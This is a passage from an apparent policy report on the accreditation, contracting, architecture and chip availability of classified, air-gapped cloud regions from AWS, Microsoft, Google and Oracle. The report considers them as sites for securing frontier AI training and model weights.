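Published estimates of the timeline are rough and come from firms that advise on secure property. In October 2025 Stolley and colleagues put accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months and predicted that demand would lengthen it. In 2026 Cushman & Wakefield put planning, construction and accreditation together at 12 to 24 months or longer. The two ranges are compatible if much of the accreditation work runs alongside construction.

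Neither firm gives a price. Stolley and colleagues say that materials and labour have become more expensive, that contractors should expect higher rents, and that upgrading an old SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it. Both estimates are for typical contractor space, so they are probably optimistic for a data centre with heavy power and cooling. A delay of a year or two also costs more when the building is full of AI chips, because newer chips soon outperform them.

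### Approving the computer system

Federal agencies approve computer systems through NIST's Risk Management Framework. For intelligence systems, ODNI's *ICD 503* (2017) replaced an older set of rules with an approach based on risk management, common standards and agencies' acceptance of one another's approvals. The framework has six main steps, and NIST later added a preparatory one. For a cluster like the one CoreWeave proposes, the steps would go roughly as follows.

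1. **Categorize.** The system's owner rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. An instruction for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, keeps the three ratings separate, whereas ordinary federal systems take the highest of the three as an overall rating. A training cluster might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but moderate for availability, since an interrupted run can resume from a checkpoint.
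2. **Select.** The owner chooses security measures, called controls, from a NIST catalogue. CNSSI 1253 lists a starting set for each rating, and the owner adds or removes controls to suit the system.
3. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and describe each one in a security plan. The cluster can inherit many physical controls, such as locks and guards, from the accredited building.
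4. **Assess.** Assessors, who should be independent of the people who built the system, test the controls and list the weaknesses. The owner writes a plan for fixing them.
5. **Authorize.** A senior official reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, the official signs the same kind of authorization that a SIPRNet site needs.
6. **Monitor.** The owner keeps checking the controls and reports significant changes, which can lead to a new assessment. Replacing a broken accelerator with an identical one should be routine, but installing a new generation of chips probably would not be.

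An authorization certifies only that the government is willing to use the system with the weaknesses the assessors found, not that the system is secure.

### Provisional authorization for clouds

A cloud complicates the framework because one provider serves many agencies, each with its own software. The Pentagon divides the approval in two. DISA assesses the provider and grants a provisional authorization at a given impact level, the agency's category for cloud systems. Each military customer then has its own official authorize the application it runs there, and relies on DISA's work for the layers underneath. "Provisional" means that the approval is only part of what a customer needs, not that it is temporary.

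The Pentagon's Impact Level 6 covers Secret data, while the intelligence agencies use ICD 503 to approve systems that hold SCI. CoreWeave and Leidos want both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as customers, so they may need approvals from both, even for identical hardware.

The nuclear weapons programme has its own approvals. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, which suggests sites across the agency can share one approval.

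### Reciprocity

Reciprocity, one agency's acceptance of another's approval, is meant to spare contractors from having to prove the same thing to several agencies. The Society of American Military Engineers' presentation *Overview of ICD/ICS 705* (2024) lists reciprocity across all 17 parts of the intelligence community among the purposes of the technical specifications.

A SCIF accredited without a waiver must be available for use by other intelligence agencies, while a SCIF with a waiver might not be. A data centre with a waiver might be able to serve only the agency that granted it, which is a problem for a cloud that needs many customers to pay for its chips. When a power or cooling requirement does not fit the SCIF standards, designers therefore have a strong reason to look for a mitigation, because the accrediting official can approve an equivalent method without a waiver.

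Reciprocity is harder for computer systems, because accepting another agency's authorization means accepting its view of how much risk is tolerable. An official who will be blamed for a breach has little reason to save a contractor time by skipping extra tests.

### Paperwork and reform

Critics of the Risk Management Framework argue that it rewards documentation more than security. An owner who describes hundreds of controls neatly can get a system approved, but the description starts to go out of date the next day, and attackers look for weaknesses that it leaves out. This criticism is fairly strong for a training cluster, where engineers may change the software daily.

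The Pentagon accepted much of this in September 2025, when it announced the new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and faulted the existing framework for relying on static checklists and manual processes. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and emphasises automation and continuous monitoring. It would suit a fast-changing cluster better, provided that the automated checks measure things that matter to an attacker and don't just speed up the existing paperwork.

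President Trump changed the wider rules for national security systems on 12 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 12. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reports that it gives the NSA more authority and re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, the body behind CNSSI 1253. These systems, including those that contractors operate for an agency, must generally meet or exceed NIST's standards, according to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). The memorandum would cover CoreWeave's classified service but not a developer training its own model for its own use. It may make requirements more uniform, which would help reciprocity, but it does not obviously make them lighter.

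The intelligence agencies have set up a shared repository of apps, according to CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* (2026). This could save repeated work if officials trust its contents.

The Pentagon announced on 3 September 2026 that it would deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs around the country so that more suppliers can take on classified work (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*). Each will still need accreditation, and according to the 2021 specifications, manufacturers' claims to sell ready-to-accredit units may be inaccurate. A mobile SCIF could give an AI developer's staff a place to read intelligence reports about threats to their company, but it could not hold a training cluster.

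## Intelligence and Pentagon cloud contracts from C2S to JWCC

An accredited data centre is expensive to build and earns nothing until customers with classified work arrive. The American government has bought isolated computing from commercial cloud companies since 2013, and it has mostly left them to bear the risk of building these data centres while demand is uncertain. An AI developer that wanted to rent isolated computing would need a provider willing to take the same risk, or would have to commit the money itself.

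### From one vendor to four

In 2013 the CIA signed a contract called Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to supply the intelligence agencies with cloud services. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) gives the contract's value as $600 million. Amazon then built a classified cloud region, a set of data centres that offers a provider's usual services only on a classified network. Amazon says its cloud began supporting classified work in 2014 and was approved for every classification level by 2017.

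C2S's successor, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), dates from 2020 and has five vendors: Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. They compete for orders at different classification levels, according to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*. Forrester calls the contract "multibillion-dollar", but the CIA did not disclose its value.

The Pentagon also began with a single vendor. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract had a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years, and Microsoft won it in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had interfered to stop it from winning. A court froze the work in early 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 with almost nothing delivered.

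The Department of Defense announced a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the same month. It selected four companies 17 months later, in December 2022, as Demarest reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* (2022).

| Contract | Vendors | Ceiling | Ordered so far | Classification levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S (2013) | Amazon | $600 million | Not public | Top Secret at first, later Secret too |
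| C2E (2020) | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Not public | Not public | Several, up to Top Secret |
| JEDI (2019, cancelled 2021) | Microsoft | $10 billion | Almost nothing | All levels planned |
| JWCC (2022) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion, shared | About $1 billion committed | Unclassified to Top Secret, including SCI |
| JWCC's successor (no award yet) | Open to large American cloud companies | $21.6 billion | Nothing | Similar to JWCC |

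A contract's ceiling is the most that customers may order under it. The ceiling doesn't commit them to spend anything, so headlines about "$9 billion contracts" are a poor guide to what a provider will earn.

### The successor to JWCC

JWCC runs until 7 December 2027 at the latest. Its main successor is JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026), the new contract has a five-year base period with an option for five more years, and bids are due on 6 October 2026.

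The schedule has slipped. MeriTalk reported in August 2025 that DISA planned to open bidding in the first months of 2026 and choose winners early in the fiscal year beginning that October. Bidding opened in September 2026 instead, and DISA now projects an award between July and September 2027, only a few months before JWCC expires. Orders already in progress could continue for up to a year after that, so a further delay would mainly block new ones.

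A companion contract called Premier will admit smaller providers. One tier covers software and "non-hyperscale" infrastructure, and might suit a cloud provider that specializes in AI chips, such as CoreWeave. Another tier is for start-ups, which could begin joining while they await provisional authorization, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. DISA expects to open bidding for Premier in early 2027.

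### What the Pentagon guaranteed

JWCC's providers got almost no guaranteed income. The Department of Defense's *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), its contract with Amazon, guarantees at least $100,000 of orders and disclaims any further obligation. The other three companies have the same minimum, for a total of $400,000.

The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) required each company to supply all its own staff, equipment and facilities, and to hold at least an interim Top Secret facility clearance on the day of the award. Under the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021), the customer pays only after an official has accepted the service and then authorized payment. Paying after acceptance is a sensible way to buy office software,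 but it does not help a provider finance a building.

Jeff Marshall, who runs DISA's hosting and computing directorate, has since counted 205 orders with a total lifecycle value of just over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. In September 2026 Washington Technology, using data from the procurement tracker GovTribe, reported that about $1 billion had been obligated. The gap probably arises because lifecycle value includes optional future years, while an obligation is money that the government has legally committed. A provider planning a new data hall can rely on the obligated money but has to guess how much of the rest will follow.

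### Why providers build first

Providers need to build classified regions before they have firm orders, because the Pentagon can award an order in about nine weeks, while a new region takes years to build and accredit. A provider that already has one is therefore likely to win the work. Customers also tend to stay, because moving software and data to another company's cloud is slow and expensive.

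Providers take a bigger financial risk on a classified region than on ordinary cloud capacity. When a commercial customer stops using a machine, the provider can rent it to any of thousands of others within minutes. A classified region has far fewer customers, and a machine that has stored classified data can't simply return to the commercial fleet. AI chips also lose value quickly while they sit idle.

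C2S reduced this risk for Amazon because the contract had no other vendor. Amazon is still building under JWCC, although its terms don't reduce the risk. In November 2025 the company announced an investment of up to $50 billion to provide 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across its government regions, including the unclassified ones. JWCC customers had obligated $564 million to Amazon in just under four years, or roughly $150 million a year. At that rate, JWCC orders would take more than 300 years to total $50 billion.

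That comparison is a bit unfair, because Amazon also sells to the intelligence agencies and nearly every civilian agency. But it suggests the company is betting on much higher government demand for AI. The words "up to" also let it spend less if that demand does not appear.

In June 2026 Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030, which they earn by moving suitable systems to AWS under C2E. CIA director John Ratcliffe has confirmed that his agency will take part. An agency that moves its systems to earn the credits probably becomes locked in to Amazon, although Amazon presents them as an escape from "rigid vendor lock-in" in the agencies' own data centres.

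### How a customer gets compute

Under JWCC, a military customer goes through roughly these steps.

1. Staff work out what they need and compare the four companies' catalogues. DISA has tools that generate much of the paperwork.
2. A contracting officer, the only kind of official who can commit the government's money, issues a task order. This is an order under the main contract that fixes the work, the price and the period. Many Pentagon organizations have their own contracting officers, so DISA does not have to place every order. Awarding one takes 45 business days on average, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026).
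3. The customer's authorizing official approves the application, and a Secret system also needs its SIPRNet connection approval.
4. The customer opens an account. A Pentagon web tool sets up the first machines and storage automatically.
5. The provider applies a quota, which limits how many machines of each type the account may run. Cloud companies usually set low starting quotas for AI chips, and a customer that needs more has to ask.
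6. The customer runs its work and the provider sends a bill.

Prices come from a catalogue. The Pentagon aims for "commercial parity", which means the same hardware, services and prices as the provider's public cloud, but the contract allows premiums, so a classified machine may cost more than its commercial equivalent.

Cloud customers can generally pay by the hour or commit to a fixed amount of capacity for a year or more at a discount. Hourly payment suits an office whose needs change from day to day, but is a poor fit for AI training, which needs thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. An isolated region has a fixed number of machines and cannot draw on commercial regions for more, so an AI developer would almost certainly have to reserve a large block in advance. The developer would then bear the risk of unused capacity, which JWCC leaves with the provider.

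### Renting as a private company

On 30 June 2026 Amazon opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets defence contractors run their own classified work in an Amazon Secret region. Contractors previously had to build and maintain systems on their own premises for this work. The service has provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, and customers pay for what they use. Amazon claims it can set up a new classified environment in days, rather than the months that buying hardware usually takes. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman was the first customer, and Amazon offered up to $20 million in credits to help other contractors move to the service.

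This is the most open route so far for a private AI company that wants accredited capacity without building it, but it has several obstacles.

- The service is only for members of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for supervising companies that hold classified information. To join, a company normally needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for specific classified work.
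- It exists to run classified workloads, and a developer's privately funded weights may not legally count as classified.
- It stops at Secret, while RAND's SL5 benchmark asks for protection equivalent to TS/SCI.
- Customers connect over private lines from their own secure facilities, so a developer would still need an accredited room for its researchers.
- It is available only in Amazon's eastern Secret region, although Amazon announced a second one in the west in June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025).

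For Top Secret work, AWS has a partnership with Westway Services Group, which rents out ICD 705 facilities in Virginia, Missouri and Colorado that are already connected to Amazon's cloud (AWS, 2025). The partners claim that access now takes weeks instead of more than three years, and also that they have cut the time by over 70%. A 70% cut from three years would leave about eleven months, so "weeks" may describe only the last part of the process.

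A tenant that cleared these hurdles would gain security oversight that is hard to buy elsewhere. Under JWCC, providers must let NSA-certified teams mount simulated attacks on the cloud, including the provider's own part of it. The teams play outsiders, insiders and "nearsiders", who can touch the hardware but cannot log in to the data. The Pentagon can also order a provider to fix a critical vulnerability within eight hours. A private tenant would benefit to the extent that it shares the infrastructure these rules cover, but it could not order the tests or see the results.

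### One vendor or several

Using one vendor should be faster and make security more uniform, since the government has one design to assess and one company's staff to clear. C2S supports the claim about speed, as Amazon was running classified work within about a year of the contract. IBM challenged that award too, but a court let it stand in late 2013.

JEDI shows how awarding a whole contract to one company can fail, because the losing bidders have a strong reason to sue. According to the Pentagon's work statement for JWCC, the effort began with a September 2017 memorandum on speeding up cloud adoption, and the Pentagon did not have a working contract until December 2022. Choosing four vendors for JWCC did not prevent every delay, but it gave the companies most likely to sue a share of the work.

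The usual arguments for using several vendors are price, resilience and bargaining power. The Department of the Navy has awarded orders to all four JWCC companies, but its stated purpose is to streamline buying and centralize its cloud costs. The prices military customers pay are mostly secret, so it is hard to tell whether competition has lowered them. Amazon's credits might reflect bargaining power, since the agencies offered them could go to four other companies. But Amazon had also agreed to $1 billion in discounts for the wider federal government the year before, so it may simply want more government business.

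Competition has also been lopsided. Washington Technology puts Amazon's share of JWCC obligations at 55% and Microsoft's at 28%, which leaves 17% for Google and Oracle together. This may be partly because not every provider could offer the higher classification levels from the start. DISA's JWCC programme manager, Alee Long, told AFCEA that the companies had built up to them over time.

Having four companies under contract provides less resilience than it appears to, because it does not protect an application that runs on only one of them. JWCC also excludes migration services, so a customer that wants to switch has to arrange the move separately. The successor contract makes data transfer and portability one of its seven main tasks, which suggests that DISA recognizes the problem.

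An AI developer should probably weigh the use of several cloud providers differently from the Pentagon. An agency can put its payroll with one company and its satellite images with another, so a breach at one exposes only part of its secrets. But a second provider for an AI model would need a complete copy of the weights, held on more machines and looked after by more people. A developer could ask several companies to bid for the work and then train the model with only one of them.

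## How AWS, Microsoft and Google build and run classified cloud regions

A company that rents space in a classified region gets the provider's design and usually the provider's staff. AWS and Microsoft run classified regions that many agencies share. Google's classified product is a disconnected cloud that a customer can install in its own building, and Oracle offers both kinds. An AI developer could likewise move its model into a provider's isolated site or install an isolated cloud at its own.

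Nearly all the public detail about these regions comes from the companies themselves. Their claims about authorization are probably reliable, since the agencies that grant authorizations are also the customers. Outsiders can't check most of the claims about isolation, staffing and speed, although manuals from independent software firms confirm parts of the architecture.

### Regions that AWS and Microsoft run

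AWS has two Top Secret regions and two Secret ones. It opened Top Secret-East in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and later added Top Secret-West. Secret-West opened on 22 October 2025, according to AWS (2025). The names show only whether a region is in the eastern or western half of the country.

Each region has several Availability Zones, which are data centres or groups of data centres with independent power and networking. The zones are close enough together to keep synchronized copies of the same data. Both Secret regions support work at Impact Level 6 (IL6) and under ICD 503. The Top Secret regions also have ICD 503 accreditation, and AWS claims that they have "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens.

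Microsoft has three Azure Government Secret regions, more than 500 miles apart and operated by cleared US citizens. The regions have IL6 and ICD 503 authorization, and their buildings meet the ICD 705 standards for SCIFs. Azure Government Top Secret opened in August 2021 with several widely separated regions, whose locations Microsoft did not disclose (Nextgov's *What a Top Secret Cloud Means for Microsoft* (2021)). The Azure government clouds have their own data centres, staff and fibre, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021).

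Microsoft describes its Top Secret regions as both "air-gapped" and natively connected to classified networks. Both can be true only if "air-gapped" is meant loosely, as it is for SIPRNet, because analysts reach the regions over a wide network. Like SIPRNet, the regions therefore depend on the security of every connected office.

### Clouds on the customer's premises

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, formerly called GDC Hosted, is a set of server racks and software that runs as a small private cloud wherever the customer installs it. The smallest version has three racks plus one for the operators' tools. Google Cloud's *Fully air-gapped* describes a typical installation as at least three zones in two locations, with an operations centre. Google is authorized to host Top Secret work for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon (Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret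 and Secret cloud authorization*). It then received IL6 authorization in May 2025, according to Palmer (2025), a Google executive.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how the system is installed. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and hardware makers deliver the racks. Staff then download the software on a connected machine, carry it in on a portable drive and compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the files, with the expected value. This catches tampering only if the expected value arrives separately, because otherwise someone who replaced the files could replace that value too.

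Google says the system never needs a connection to the internet or to Google, but a particular installation may still have connections. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* lists features for reaching "the internet or other networks" and for encrypted links to outside systems. Anyone relying on the product's isolation should therefore check how the customer has configured it.

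A 100-gigabit link also joins the racks to the equipment that serves the operations centre. It could carry a 5-terabyte checkpoint in under seven minutes, so a developer would have to guard the operations centre as strictly as the data hall or put a much slower link between them.

Oracle's equivalent, Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, starts with two regions that the customer or a partner operates. Oracle (2026) claims it can be ready in about 12 months from empty data-centre floor space, which leaves out construction and perhaps accreditation. Oracle, the only source for these figures, also says that it operates ten regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for Top Secret work and special access programs (Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

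### What a disconnected region must duplicate

Cloud engineers distinguish between the control plane, which is the software that creates and manages machines, and the data plane, which does the customers' work. According to Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, if the control plane of Amazon's machine rental service fails, machines that are already running keep running. But nobody can start or change a machine until the control plane recovers.

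Commercial regions depend on each other more than their customers may notice. According to AWS's *Global services*, all the company's commercial regions share a single control plane for identity, in the us-east-1 region. Every other region has a data plane that checks logins and permissions. The control plane for public name lookup is also in us-east-1.

If a commercial region in Oregon were cut off from us-east-1, its machines would keep running and existing permissions would still work, but nobody could add a user or change a permission. Customers also couldn't create many kinds of database or load balancer, since each new one needs a public DNS name. A classified region would have these limits permanently if it lacked its own copy of everything in the table.

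| Function | What it does | What goes wrong without a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Creates, changes and deletes machines | The region can only go on running what it already has |
| Identity | Checks who is asking and what they may do | Nobody can add or remove users |
| Billing | Counts each customer's use | The provider cannot charge, and agencies cannot control spending |
| Monitoring | Collects logs and raises alarms | Faults and intruders go unnoticed |
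| Software repositories | Store the packages and system images that machines install | New machines start up with nothing to run |
| Name lookup | Turns a service's name into a network address | Programs cannot find each other |
| Time | Keeps all clocks in agreement | Logs don't line up, and valid logins may look expired |
| Certificates | Prove that a server is the one it claims to be | Programs refuse to connect, or connect to impostors |

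AWS isolates its regions using partitions, groups of regions that share an identity system. A login from one partition does not work in another, and tools that copy data between regions work only within a partition, according to AWS's *Partitions*. The security software maker Prowler describes AWS's separate "ISO" partitions as air-gapped from the internet. Prowler's scanning tool can't check them until the user adds their details by hand.

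AWS's *Design approach* gives the fullest public list of what a new partition needs. It covers the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, an unclassified service in Germany with its own accounts, identity system, billing, name lookup, root certificate authority, security centre and staff. The service is less isolated than a classified region because it can send internal measurements out of Europe so that AWS's global teams can help with capacity and performance. Its staff also have a replica of the source code in case communications fail (ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*). An isolated region would need such a copy even more, since its engineers may have to diagnose a fault without sending anything out.

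Companies whose products have to work in the classified regions provide independent evidence about them. According to *GigaVUE Cloud Suite for AWS Secret Regions*, a manual for Gigamon's network monitoring software, the regions use different network names, and the software must use an access portal to get temporary credentials tied to a particular agency and role. Customers may need to install a different root certificate before the software will trust the region's servers, according to Gigamon's *Configure Custom Settings for AWS Secret and Top Secret Regions*. Gigamon's *Configure Custom Settings for Azure Secret and Top Secret Regions* gives the same instruction for Microsoft's regions.

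Google calculates bills inside the isolated system, and no customer's usage appears in its ordinary cloud console. This would matter to an AI developer because a rival who saw its GPU hours could tell when a training run started and how big it was. Google's IL6-authorized services also include Harbor, which stores packaged software, and local monitoring and certificate services (Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*).

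Timekeeping gets little attention in these documents. Many data centres take the time from satellite signals or internet servers. An isolated site can't use an internet server, so it needs a satellite receiver or its own atomic clock. A receiver only takes signals in, but its antenna cable still passes through the shielded wall.

Separate copies of the cloud limit how far a break-in can spread, since a password stolen from the commercial cloud is useless in the classified one. But each copy probably runs much of the same code, so a flaw in the commercial version is likely to exist in the isolated one too. Updates reach isolated regions through a cross-domain solution or on physical media.

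Before disconnecting an existing cluster from the internet, a developer's engineers would have to find each outside service its training software depends on and replace it with a local one. The software may download packages when it starts, check a licence online or send its logs to an outside service.

### Launching one GPU machine

Suppose an engineer wants a machine with eight GPUs. The isolated column below combines details from AWS's and Google's systems, so no single region works exactly this way.

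| Step | Commercial region | Isolated region |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in | From a laptop on the internet | From a terminal in an accredited room, through a portal that gives out temporary credentials |
| 2. Reach the service | Public name lookup and a certificate that the laptop already trusts | Local names and a certificate authority that staff installed beforehand |
| 3. Check permission | The region's copy of a shared identity system | An identity system that serves only the isolated partition |
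| 4. Check the quota | An automatic limit, which the engineer can ask the provider to raise | A limit and a GPU allocation that an administrator has set |
| 5. Find a free machine | If there is none, try another region | If there is none, try a sister region at the same classification or wait |
| 6. Load an operating system | Choose one from a public catalogue | Use an image that staff have already brought in |
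| 7. Install AI software | Download it from the internet | Copy it from an internal repository |
| 8. Run and pay | The provider's wider organization can watch for faults and send the bill | Local staff watch for faults, and a local system calculates the bill |

Commercial and isolated clouds share some checks. Every AWS operation has to pass the identity system (AWS). Commercial customers also have GPU quotas, which Google sets separately for each GPU type and region (Google Cloud's *GPU quota*). On the isolated Google system, most GPU configuration needs administrator access, so an ordinary user may have to ask an administrator for help (Google Cloud).

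Ordinary software often fails at step 6. Red Hat's *AWS*, a bug report on its OpenShift software, records that installation in a secret partition failed if the user had not specified a custom system image. Red Hat fixed this by making the installer check for one before it starts.

The launch may take only minutes in either region if a machine is free and the image is ready. Delays arise when something is missing. A researcher who needs a newly released library can install it in a commercial region with one command, but in an isolated region someone has to approve it, scan it and bring it in. A developer could reduce these delays by importing a large collection of packages in advance, but each package is a possible route for sabotage.

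### Fixed capacity

AWS advertises that customers can start "hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes", and makes much the same claim for its Secret cloud. This requires machines that are already installed and idle. AWS's commercial cloud can usually meet a sudden request because it has a huge fleet and many customers whose needs peak at different times. But in a classified region, a crisis could make every agency want more machines on the same day.

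Quotas then become a way to ration machines. Raising one agency's quota doesn't add chips, so the extra machines must come from unused stock or from somebody else's share. On Google's system, platform administrators manage quotas for the customer's projects (Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*). An AI developer would need a similar arrangement to decide, for example, whether a long training run or urgent safety tests should get machines first.

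A classified region cannot use commercial capacity, but a second region at the same classification helps with small jobs and disaster recovery, since customers can run separate copies of their software in each. It helps little with a single large training run, which needs its chips close together.

None of these products appears to have been designed for frontier training. Google says its isolated system can grow to hundreds of racks per region. If each rack held four machines with eight GPUs each, 100,000 GPUs would need 3,125 racks. The system's network also gives each rack at most 1.6 terabits per second to the rest of the installation, enough for only four accelerators to use 400-gigabit connections at full speed. A developer could adopt the identity, billing and repository software but would need a different network for the chips.

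### Spare parts and failed drives

An isolated site needs its own stock of spare parts because every delivery has to pass the site's security checks. Suppose a region had 10,000 accelerators, 5% of them failed each year and replacements took three months to arrive. It would need about 125 spares, a little over 1% of the total, to cover the expected failures during that wait. The developer could afford that, but would also need spare network switches, cooling pumps and other rarer parts whose failure can stop many machines at once.

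A commercial data centre can send a broken drive back to its maker for a replacement, but staff in a classified region destroy it, because it may still hold secrets and they can't reliably erase a drive that no longer responds. For customers of its isolated system, Google offers cleared technicians, secure shipment and help with destroying drives and other devices.

The same rule would suit a training cluster, where a drive may hold part of a checkpoint. Encrypting the drives reduces the danger, but the developer would then have to trust that nobody had copied the keys.

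The case for destroying failed accelerators is weaker because their main memory loses its contents without power, although their circuit boards may have small chips that keep data without it. If the 500 that failed each year cost $30,000 apiece, destroying them would cost $15 million a year and prevent the manufacturer from finding out why they failed. A developer might reasonably remove and destroy those chips and return the rest, if the manufacturer agrees.

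Servers can carry secrets or malicious code from one customer to the next. Oracle says it wipes and reinstalls a server's firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, every time it assigns the server to a customer. An AI developer could do the same between projects.

### Who runs the region, and whom the customer trusts

AWS and Microsoft run their classified regions with their own cleared employees. Customers get experienced operators without having to recruit them, but those operators control the hardware that holds every customer's data. A clearance reduces the risk that one of them is a spy but doesn't eliminate it.

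Technical limits on the operators can help. AWS says its Nitro system, which controls the machines it rents out, gives its staff no way to read customers' data on them. According to *Design approach*, the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. But AWS describes this for its European cloud, and a design review cannot show that every machine in a classified region matches the design.

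Google, a partner or the customer can operate Google's isolated system. Google also sells a portable version in a wheeled case. Google or a delegate installs it and hands it over to the customer, who handles updates and monitoring (Google Cloud). When the customer is the operator, Google's staff have no routine access to the data. The customer still has to trust Google's code and the hardware maker's supply chain, and it needs its own skilled operators.

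Oracle estimates that an isolated region needs about 50 operators at first. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so 50 would fill around ten posts at a time, possibly across two regions. That is few people to handle a serious fault, and Oracle offers on-call support for problems that local staff can't solve. To use it, operators would have to describe the fault without revealing anything secret, or admit a cleared specialist to the site. Yet experts told RAND that only the low tens of people should have access to a model's weights, and 50 is already more than that.

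Hiring a contractor avoids the recruitment problem but adds another company that the customer must trust. Google's documentation describes separate roles for maintaining infrastructure, managing users and building applications. A contractor could take only the maintenance role, but whoever maintains the machines may be able to get around the limits that other staff set.

An AI developer that rented a region from Amazon, Microsoft or Google would also put its weights in a competitor's custody, because all three companies make their own AI models. Some developers already accept this in the commercial cloud, presumably because they trust the contract and the provider's reputation.

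A developer that ran the system itself would keep the weights away from competitors, but it would then control the hardware, the user accounts and the model, which might make it easier for an insider to act alone. It should at least put infrastructure and model access under different managers, and require one person from each side for any bulk copy of the weights.

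## How far classified regions trail commercial ones in services and AI chips

An AI developer that rented space in a classified region would probably get older chips and fewer services than the same provider's commercial customers. Public announcements suggest AI chips usually reach classified regions about a year after they reach commercial ones. Some ordinary products have taken three years, while one recent AI model took five weeks.

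### Counting services

The best public comparison is AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, a table of the services the Pentagon has authorized at each impact level. It lists 170 services for AWS's commercial regions in the United States and 79 (46% as many) for its Secret regions.

That percentage is only a rough guide, because the table counts authorizations and so misses commercial services that lack one. Lake Formation, a tool for managing large stores of data, is authorized only in the Secret regions, although commercial customers also use it. On the other hand, some services missing from the classified regions would be nearly useless without the internet. CloudFront speeds up the delivery of public websites, and Shield protects them from floods of hostile traffic.

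The Secret regions have most of what a training run needs, including GPU machines, fast file storage, and SageMaker AI, AWS's tool for training models. They lack authorization for AgentCore, which runs AI agents, and for Parallel Computing Service, which manages large clusters. A developer with good engineers could build its own substitute for either.

Microsoft publishes a product roadmap that compares its Secret regions with its unclassified government regions, not its commercial ones. In the April 2026 version, more than 30 entries were awaiting review for Secret use. Microsoft had no plan to bring other services, such as Azure Databricks and Azure Maps, to Secret, although they were available at every unclassified government level.

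Less information is public about Top Secret regions. Windows Central's *Microsoft's new Azure Government Top Secret can handle highly classified data* reports that the Top Secret cloud opened with over 60 services in August 2021, when Azure's Secret regions had 73 (Redmondmag). Microsoft now refers customers to their account representatives for details of its Top Secret authorizations. Oracle claims that its isolated regions offer more than 200 services, the same as its public cloud, but outsiders can't easily verify this.

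### Chips and dates

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips belong to the Hopper generation. Blackwell came next, then Blackwell Ultra, an improved version. The table compares the month a product became generally available on a provider's commercial cloud with the month the provider or the government announced it for a classified region.

| Product | Commercial | Classified | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs software across many machines | June 2018 | Secret, August 2021 | 38 months |
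| Azure OpenAI Service | January 2023 | Top Secret, January 2025; Secret, February 2025 | 24 to 25 months |
| AWS M6id machines with Intel processors | May 2022 | Secret, June 2025 | 37 months |
| Nvidia L4 on AWS, a small GPU for running models | April 2024 | Secret, February 2025 | 10 months |
| Nvidia H100 on AWS | July 2023 | Secret, August 2024 | 13 months |
| Nvidia H200 on Azure | October 2024 | Secret and Top Secret, December 2025 | 14 months |
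| Nvidia Blackwell on Azure | 2025 | No known announcement | At least a year so far |
| Nvidia Blackwell on AWS | May 2025 | No known announcement | Over 16 months so far |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra on AWS | November 2025 | No known announcement | Over 10 months so far |

The H100 is the newest training chip that AWS appears to have announced for its Secret regions (AWS, 2024), while its commercial customers can rent Blackwell Ultra machines in places including Hyderabad and São Paulo (AWS, 2026). The newest chip in Microsoft's classified regions appears to be the H200, which arrived in December 2025 according to Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025). Microsoft had announced the same machines for commercial customers by October 2024, when Cloudfleet (2024), a cloud company, reposted the announcement.

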